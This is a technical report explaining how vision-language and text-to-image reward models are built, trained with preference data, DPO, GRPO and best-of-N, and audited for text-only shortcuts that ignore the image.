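# Explaining and auditing vision-language models through their reward models and alignment training

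## Vision-language models, preference data and reward models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a chart or solve a geometry problem from the diagram. A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt. Developers build both kinds in two broad stages. Pretraining on very large collections of images and text gives a model most of its abilities. Alignment training, which is shorter, then uses preferences or rewards to change how the model behaves.

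A reward is a number assigned to one output, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem. No such check exists for taste or helpfulness, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on pairs of outputs from which a person or another AI model chose the better one. When a captioning model invents objects, or an image generator gives every face the same smooth skin, the cause may be those choices, what the reward model learned from them, or how training used the reward.

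"Vision-language" in the title covers both kinds of system, because the reward for either usually comes from a network that takes both an image and text as input. In the rest of the report, "vision-language model" means the kind that answers in words.

### How an image gets in, and how one comes out

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the patches of an image into a list of vectors. A small network called the projector maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for its own word tokens. The language model then processes the projected patches and the question as one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this as

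$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $f$ the language model. Their experiment shows how little connecting tissue this takes. They joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion, and trained nothing but a 50-million-parameter projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, accuracy went from 42.3% without the images to 56.8% with them.

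Developers usually train more than the projector. The Qwen Team (2025) first trained the projector of the Qwen3-VL models alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Whichever parts are trained, the language model cannot recover visual detail that the encoder and projector have dropped. The same limit applies to reward models built from these parts.

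Most text-to-image models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed this process through 40 steps, scoring the model's prediction of the final image at each one. Every image scored badly until about step 15, and after step 30 the scores separated good images from bad ones. Unlike language models, which assign a probability to any complete answer, these generators don't provide one for a finished image, so training methods developed for text had to be adapted.

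### One preference pair

A preference pair for captioning consists of a photograph, a request for a caption, two captions, and a label marking the better one. For example, a photograph of two horses by a red fence could be paired with the captions "two brown horses beside a red fence" and "two brown horses beside a blue fence", with the first marked as better. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made thousands of such pairs by taking captions from the web and changing a fact in each with a simple text edit.

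The pair doesn't include the reason for the preference. That hardly matters here because the two captions differ in only one word, but ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, and a reward model can learn any of them. Li and colleagues also tried pairing human-written captions with model-written captions of the same images, marking the human ones as better. The resulting reward model picked the right answer only 36% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%, and it tended to favour captions with more invented content. They attribute this to such pairs differing in author, length and style as well as in truth.

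For a text-to-image model, a preference pair consists of one prompt and two images. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected these pairs through a web app where a user typed a prompt, got two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked the user to choose again.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Suppose a reward model $r$ gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same input $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The probability that a rater prefers the first is then

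$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

Suppose the red-fence caption scores 2.0 and the blue-fence caption scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a rater prefers the true caption, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70, so training makes larger corrections for pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

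A reward model's predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same input, so scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same result as scores of 2 and 0.5. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that adding any quantity that depends only on the input leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A caption that scores 2.0 for one photograph is therefore not necessarily better than a caption that scores 1.0 for another, which is easy to forget when a chart shows average reward going up.

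### Three kinds of reward model

The simplest design for judging text answers starts from a finished vision-language model and replaces its last layer. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a scalar head, which outputs a single number after the last token of the answer. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so the preference data could change how the model uses visual information but not what the encoder extracts.

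Their data came to about 190,000 pairs, some 70% of them with images. People judged about 50,000 comparisons on science and mathematics problems, while GPT-4o made the judgements in one of the large public datasets they included. The team also had GPT-4o write a new answer wherever a preliminary reward model gave the preferred answer a low score or scored it only slightly above the rejected one. Anyone who finds an odd preference in this reward model therefore cannot assume that it came from people.

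*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same base model with a two-layer head and 2.8 million preference pairs from seven datasets, four of them text only. When the researchers trained on one dataset at a time, the model trained on 378,000 text-only pairs scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly above the 69.8% for the model trained on two million multimodal pairs. They attribute this to the safety and maths content of the text data, though wording alone can also reveal which answer is preferred. On VL-RewardBench, where one of the main tasks is spotting invented image content, the text-only model scored much lower than the multimodal one, 59.8% against 78.7%.

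A generative judge keeps the language model's last layer and writes its verdict as text. In the format *MSRL* (2026) describes, the judge receives the input and both answers, may write an assessment of each, and ends with a token for the winner. It can be trained on the same pairs as a scalar head, often with written reasoning added. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate that reasoning for their comparison. A model judge can be trained this way, or it can be a strong vision-language model prompted to judge without special training.

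Neither design is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues trained both on the same preference data. The judge trained to reason at length averaged 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench against 64.5% for the scalar head, with most of the gap in safety and coding, but the scalar head led on VL-RewardBench, 75.6% to 71.4%. The scalar head also takes much less compute to run, though they concede that it looks like a "black box". A judge gives written reasons, although these may not be what produced its verdict. Some systems combine the designs by writing a critique and then scoring it with a scalar head. Another compromise, in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), puts all the candidate answers through a scalar model in one pass so that it can compare them directly.

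Reward models for pictures have a separate history. The early ones adapted CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, or BLIP, a related model that mixes the two inputs more closely. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on 583,747 choices by users of their app, multiplies the CLIP vector of the prompt by that of the image:

$$s(x,y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) \cdot T$$

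with $T$ a learned scale. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. The human "experts", friends and colleagues of the researchers who did not know what the user had in mind, managed 68.0%. PickScore also tended to choose prettier images than plain CLIP did, at times at the expense of the prompt.

ImageReward added a scalar head to BLIP and learned from 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators, who agreed with one another only 65.3% of the time (Xu et al.). *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2, 2023) returned to CLIP and trained it on 798,090 human choices.

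Recent scorers have moved to the scalar-head design. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL and gathered 1.17 million comparisons, most with 9 to 19 annotators per pair. They trained only on pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%, which gives clean labels but leaves out the pictures people disagree about. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 pairs of images from a single newer generator, with separate labels for how well a picture follows the prompt and how good it looks.

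### What training does with the reward

Alignment training usually begins from a model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen Team used about 1.2 million examples for this fine-tuning. The data contain good answers but no comparisons, so the model doesn't learn from them which of its own attempts is better.

In reinforcement learning from a reward model, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength is usually written $\beta$, keeps the model close to the reference model, a copy from before this training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model this way in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*. They also used their reward model without training the chat model further, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which is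 called best-of-N.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model trained under the penalty just described carries a reward in its own probabilities:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains directly on the pairs. If training quadruples the probability of the red-fence caption and halves that of the blue-fence caption, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their implicit rewards are about 0.14 and −0.07. Anyone who can get these probabilities from both models can calculate the implicit reward of any answer.

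Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several answers to one question. The version in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update favours the right ones. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

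The rewards often come from an automatic check. Lee and colleagues used a variant of GRPO on 16,384 maths problems turned into images. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer, and the rest was for format and for writing out some reasoning. Image generators have their own versions of DPO and GRPO, and *HPSv3++* lists Diffusion-DPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

### Explaining, predicting and auditing

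People study rewards and alignment training with three aims, and evidence that serves one may be useless for another.

Explaining a behaviour means finding what in training produced it. Plausible explanations are easy to invent, so good evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, such as one group of preference pairs, and retraining with everything else the same. Predicting means saying what further training will do before running it, then checking whether that happens. Auditing means looking for faults with a test that specifies the inputs, the measurement and what result counts as a failure. An auditor can find a fault without knowing its cause, but a clean result is evidence only against faults that the test could have caught.

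Li and colleagues trained two scalar heads on the same frozen vision-language model, using edited captions divided by whether CLIP could detect the edit. The heads were similarly accurate on a standard reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (content the image does not support). An audit that relied on the benchmark would have rated them about equal. The heads differed only in their training pairs, so the pairs explain the gap in judging hallucinations.

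The same researchers then retrained a head on a captioning model's own mistakes, which automatic checks had labelled. When this head chose among candidate captions, the score on CHAIR, a measure of invented objects, was 5.1 points lower than with the captioning model alone. The head's accuracy dropped on every reward benchmark they used, so predicting its usefulness from those benchmarks would have given the wrong answer.

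## How a reward changes a model's outputs

When training raises a reward and penalises drift from the reference model, an exact formula gives the optimal model's probability for each output. The formula uses the output's probability under the reference model, its reward and the strength of the penalty. DPO is based on this formula, as are most attempts to infer from a finished model what its training rewarded.

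### The optimum under a penalty

Let $x$ be the input, which for a vision-language model means the image and the question together, and let $y$ be a complete answer. The reference model gives that answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the model in training gives it $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the reward model gives it the score $r(x,y)$. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

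The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from $\pi$. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues find the maximum by folding the reward into the divergence. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so

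$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

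The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the weight of the evidence. It also points out that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. An image generator trained to that optimum would produce the same picture every time it received the same prompt.

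### How a small gap grows

Take the photograph of two horses by a red fence again. Suppose the reference model writes the true caption 25% of the time and the blue-fence caption 75% of the time, and a reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.5. Dividing the formula for one caption by the formula for the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{red})}{\pi^*(\text{blue})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{red})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{blue})} \times e^{(2.0 - 1.5)/\beta}$$

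At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148. The odds go from 3 to 1 against the true caption to about 49 to 1 in its favour, so the model writes it 98% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is about 2.7, and the model still gets the fence wrong slightly more often than right.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the true caption only about 62% of the time. With a weak penalty, training can turn that mild preference into a near-certainty. It can also amplify preferences that nobody intended. If a reward model gives cheerful captions an extra 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ training multiplies the odds of a cheerful caption over an otherwise equal one by about 2.7.

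Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Readers can therefore infer little from a published value of $\beta$ about how strongly training favored high-scoring outputs unless they also know the scale of the scores.

### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N selection puts the reward to use without changing the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact output probabilities when no two outputs tie:

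$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that one sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With the two captions, this is the chance that at least one of $N$ samples is the true caption, $1 - 0.75^N$. Four samples give 68%, and 14 give the same 98% as training to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$.

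Selection, though, depends only on which caption scores higher, not on the size of the gap. If the captions' scores differed by 0.001, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would hardly differ from the reference model, while best-of-14 would still pick the higher-scoring caption 98% of the time. So when a reward model scores two captions almost equally, noise in those scores affects selection more than penalised training.

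Researchers compare the two methods fairly by plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues proved that $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many had taken to be the exact divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the expression reaches 3.2 at $N = 64$ and keeps growing with $N$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends such bounds to continuous outputs, which include images.

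Selecting the best of many outputs can raise the reward score much more than training on the same reward. Xu and colleagues tried both with ImageReward on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early open image generator. On prompts from real users, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.11 to 1.34 with best-of-64 selection, but only to 0.61 with their fine-tuning method. People preferred the selected images to the original model's 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the fine-tuned model's images. However, selection requires generating 64 images for each prompt.

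### Reading the reward back out

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward that DPO trains on. To compute it, an auditor gives both models the same image and question, sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens under each model, and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can still rank the answers, because $\beta$ is positive and the same for every answer.

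Suppose the question is "What colour is the fence?" and the two models give four answers these made-up probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | Aligned model | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fence is red." | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| "The fence is blue." | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| "Red." | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| "Blue." | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

The aligned model's most likely answer, "Red.", looks correct. However, the implicit reward is higher for a false full sentence than for a true one-word answer. Training favoured full sentences so strongly that this preference can outweigh accuracy, and the auditor can now test for this fault on other images.

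The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for every answer to one input, so it does not affect their ranking. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a quantity that depends only on the input to the reward changes neither the optimal model nor the predicted preferences, so this term cannot be recovered from that model's outputs, however many are sampled.

This limit is easy to overlook in vision-language models, where the image is part of the input. Comparing one answer's implicit reward under two different images leaves two different $Z$ terms, which need not cancel, so the comparison would be an unsafe way to measure the reward. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training loss from comparisons of this kind and leaves out the $Z$ terms. The loss can still teach a model to use the image. Training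 with it improved LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open vision-language model, by an average of 30% across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 21% for ordinary DPO.

Implicit reward models are also sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same text preferences, starting from the same six language models. The implicit ones lost more accuracy when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. This is because an explicit reward model scores a summary of the whole answer, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, so raising the reward for one sentence may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. An auditor should therefore reword the answers and check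 that the ranking holds.

A high implicit reward also doesn't show that the model can generate the answer. Razin and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never generated a valid route.

### What the formula predicts, and where it breaks down

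Before training anything, a developer can use the formula to estimate how often the model at the optimum would invent objects. The developer samples, say, a thousand captions from the reference model, weights each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and computes the weighted share that contain an invented object. The estimate becomes unreliable when $\beta$ is small, because a few captions then carry nearly all the weight.

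The formula describes the optimum $\pi^*$ but not how training approaches it. Real training may stop well short of $\pi^*$, and the network may be unable to represent it at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the chosen one. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping training at a given divergence. To explain a finished model, it is better to measure how far training moved it than to rely on the $\beta$ in its settings.

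Reward errors can do a lot of damage even when they affect only rare outputs. For example, suppose the reference model writes a certain garbled caption once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.0 above every other caption. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the garbled caption's odds by about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of all captions. At $\beta = 0.5$, it makes up less than one in a thousand. Best-of-N picks the garbled caption whenever it appears in a batch, which happens in under 1% of batches of 64 but 63% of batches of 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N suffers from reward hacking once $N$ is large.

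At the other extreme, a reward has little effect on answers the reference model almost never gives. If the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of one in a trillion, multiplying that by 148 makes no practical difference. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) shows how this limits training on preference pairs whose better answer comes from a person or a stronger model. If the reference model would almost never write that answer, DPO can't effectively teach it, however good the answer is. The paper's remedy is to make such answers more likely through supervised fine-tuning, then start DPO from the resulting model. An auditor therefore can't treat a behaviour's absence after training as evidence that the reward disfavours it.

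### Recovering rewards from trained models

In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the implicit reward on a vision-language model, using it to rank the model's own answers. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,700 examples and sampled five answers to each question about an image. For each answer, they computed the log ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the previous one, once with the image and once without, and divided by the answer's length. The score was the with-image ratio, minus a penalty if the without-image ratio was higher. They used the best and worst answers as a preference pair for a variant of DPO, and ran the cycle twice.

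On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, the rate of invented objects fell from 54.7% in the original model to 24.0% after fine-tuning and 8.7% after the second round. With a fixed set of human-labelled pairs instead of the model's own, it fell only to 17.3%. These results support the implicit reward less strongly than they seem to, for two reasons. First, ranking answers by the with-image ratio alone led to a rate of 14.1%, and ranking them by the without-image ratio led to 15.2%, so a score computed without the image worked almost as well. Second, the training loss also contained a separate term that pushes the model to depend on the image. Without that term the rate was 19.3%, so much of the improvement depended on it.

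Lower hallucination rates are only indirect evidence that a recovered reward is right. A direct check needs a model whose true reward is known. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on text-only models in *IR³*. They took language models trained by reinforcement learning against five known reward models and tried to recover each reward from the answers alone, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Their scoring network is given one answer from the aligned model and four from the model before alignment, and learns to score the aligned model's answer highest. It doesn't need access to either model's probabilities.

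On average, the recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 85.8% of answer pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.865. The researchers then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the original aligned models 48.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The method captures the main direction of training, but it could miss a rare fault if that fault falls among the 14% of pairs where the rewards disagree.

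In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) compare two image generators at each denoising step, because the probability of a finished picture isn't available. They train a network so that its score rises fastest in the direction of the difference between the two models' outputs. In the ideal case, this determines the score up to a constant. For Stable Diffusion and a version modified to be safer, the network gave lower scores to images with violent or hateful content, as expected. But this pair of models has no known reward to compare against, so we can't tell from this result how accurate the recovered score is.

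## Whether the reward depends on the image

In the IRIS experiment, a score computed without the image chose training pairs almost as well as a score computed with it. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it falls whenever the preferred answer scores higher, whatever the reason. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or smoother than the rejected ones, a reward model can rank them correctly from the text alone. This text-only shortcut works only as long as new answers follow the same pattern.

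### Three datasets, nine tests

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models depend on these shortcuts. They gave InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, a scalar head and trained one copy on each of three preference datasets. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training questions, and GPT-4V judged four answers to each. POVID has about 16,000, and its rejected answers are standard answers with invented content inserted. RLHF-V has about 5,000, and its preferred answers are a model's answers after people corrected the mistakes in them.

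They then tested each reward model on held-out questions from all three datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly; random guessing would average 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averages 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID scores 100% on its own test set and slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of data doesn't explain the differences. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions averages 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on the full set.

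Reward models trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points on their own datasets, and models trained with images but tested without them lost 2.8. The text alone is therefore nearly enough to predict the labels in all three datasets, and models trained with images still relied on it. The text-only models also did badly on the datasets they weren't trained on, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to one dataset rather than what makes an answer good in general.

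But a small drop when images are removed is not always a fault. A polite refusal of a dangerous request is better than compliance whatever the image shows, and an arithmetic error is visible in the text. Zhang and colleagues found text-only preference data useful for training their multimodal reward model, BaseReward. The transfer tests matter because they show which preferences hold elsewhere.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

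Poor transfer could have other causes, such as new topics or different labelling rules. Li and colleagues therefore devised a measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD), that ties the errors to the shortcut. They start with an ordinary reward model trained on one dataset with its images. They train a second, text-only reward model from the same initial weights on the same pairs without the images. Then they run the text-only model on a test set from a different dataset and split the pairs by whether it ranks them correctly. Finally, they test the ordinary model, with images, on each part:

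$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only model right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only model wrong}}$$

Suppose the new test set has 400 pairs, and the text-only model gets 240 right and 160 wrong. The ordinary model ranks 204 of those 240 correctly (85%) but only 72 of the other 160 (45%), so its SFD is 40 points. It does worse than guessing when the wording favors the wrong response, but its overall accuracy is 69%, which looks mediocre but usable.

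The measured values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six transfers and averaged 39.5. Even a reward model that used images well would probably show some gap, because mislabelled and ambiguous pairs are hard for any model, with or without the image. The definition doesn't separate that effect from the shortcut. Still, difficult pairs alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 40 or 50 points in one model's accuracy between the two parts of a test set.

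### Traces in the wording

POVID shows how a shortcut gets into the data. An automatic process made its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones, and the insertions often add description that the question didn't ask for. In a made-up example, the question is "What colour is the bus?", the preferred answer is "The bus is red", and the rejected one is "The bus is blue, and several people are waiting beside it with umbrellas". A reward model can identify the rejected answer by the extra description, without using the image to check the colour. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers to one such question, both the ordinary and the text-only reward models failed to score the right one higher.

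Answer length seems to explain only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly on versions of the test sets in which preferred and rejected answers were equally long. In the original pairs, the preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID, 59.8% of VLFeedback and 67.8% of RLHF-V, so a model could do better than chance by choosing the shorter answer in POVID and the longer one in the other two. Other cues, like the stray description in POVID, remain after the lengths are balanced, and nobody has a full list of them.

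Prompted model judges have a similar problem without any training on these datasets. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that removing the image lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human choices by 1.0 point on one benchmark and 3.2 on another. They then used GPT-4o, without the images, to mark the more informative answer in each pair. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's choices 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Making the answers similar in length narrowed that gap from 59.0 points to 44.6.

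The judges could often answer the same questions correctly when asked directly, so poor perception of the image doesn't fully explain their errors. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them, and then compare each with the merged version. Agreement on the hard cases rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

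Since nobody can list every shortcut, Li and colleagues let a text-only reward model find them. They train it alongside the ordinary one and, for each preference pair, compare the two losses. With $L$ for the ordinary model's loss and $L_{\text{text}}$ for the text-only model's, the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L + L_{\text{text}}}$$

If both models have a loss of 0.20 on a pair, the image adds nothing and the weight is 0.5. If the text-only model ranks the pair wrongly, with a loss of 1.70, while the ordinary model's loss is 0.20, the weight is 0.89. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the image helps to rank. The text-only model isn't needed after training, so running the reward model takes no more compute than before.

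Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, but fell by 1.2 points on the models' own datasets. SFD fell in all six transfers. Smaller versions of the base model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points.

The repair also improved the reward model's choices among answers. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from InternVL2-8B, kept the one with the highest reward, and had GPT-4o grade it. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. Selecting with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, even though that reward model was 87% accurate on its own test set. Selecting with the repaired one raised the score to 44.5.

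Reweighting can only use pairs that are already in the data, and in POVID, where a text-only model reaches 99.5%, very few pairs require the image. Giving the model a more detailed view of the image does not make up for this lack of pairs, since SFD barely changed when Li and colleagues raised the number of image tiles from 6 to 12.

### Building pairs without a style difference

Another approach is to keep the shortcut out of the data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, trace much of the problem to which models wrote the answers. When several models answer each question and people rank the answers, the strongest model wins most often, and the reward model can learn to recognise its style. When a single model writes all the rejected answers, the reward model can likewise learn to mark down that model's style.

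Their method therefore takes all the candidate answers to a question from one model, picked at random from a pool of six, so that good and bad answers share a style. GPT-5.2, given the correct answer, scores the candidates. If they are all good, the model that wrote them answers again from a copy of the image with added noise, which tends to produce mistakes without changing the style. If they are all bad, a randomly chosen commercial model writes a better one. The good and bad answers then come from different models, though not always the same two. GPT-5.2 then scores each answer again separately, and the method keeps a pair only if the same answer scores higher both times.

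The result was 337,000 pairs. With equal amounts of data, reward models trained on these pairs beat those trained on four public datasets. For example, they scored 78.9% over three benchmarks combined, compared with 72.7% for VLFeedback. This doesn't show that less style bias caused the improvement, because the questions, the scoring model and the access to correct answers also changed. An ablation tested the extra candidates and the second round of scoring, but every version took its candidates from a single model. The researchers also didn't test their reward model without images, which would have directly checked whether the reward depends on them.

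Zhang and colleagues also dispute some of the BaseReward results. They say that its published scores on the parts of VL-RewardBench are inconsistent with its overall score, and that others can't reproduce the results because the model and some of its training data are not public.

### DPO can ignore the image too

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can pick up the same shortcuts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed this in *mDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a test of hallucination, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better, which means DPO was teaching the model about good answers through the text.

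Their remedy was to add pairs in which only the image differs. The answer stays the same, and the loss rewards the model for finding it more fitting with the original image $m$ than with a small random crop $m'$. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward and $q$ for the question, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m, q, y_w) - \hat r(m', q, y_w)\big)$$

mDPO adds one more term to keep the preferred answer's implicit reward above zero, because DPO can make even the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The share of Bunny's image descriptions with invented objects was 43.0% before preference training, 44.3% after DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. On another test, however, Bunny's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in the images after mDPO (67.4%) than after DPO (74.1%), so part of the improvement may come from saying less.

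*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) objects that this loss leaves out the $Z$ terms, which don't cancel when the two sides have different images. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with mDPO to compare it with their own method, the model improved by only 0.2% on average, far less than the 21% from ordinary DPO. Their method, which contrasts each image with three carefully chosen ones, gave a 30% improvement, but only 22% when the three were random photographs. The choice of contrasting image seems to matter a lot. However, these averages combine very different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

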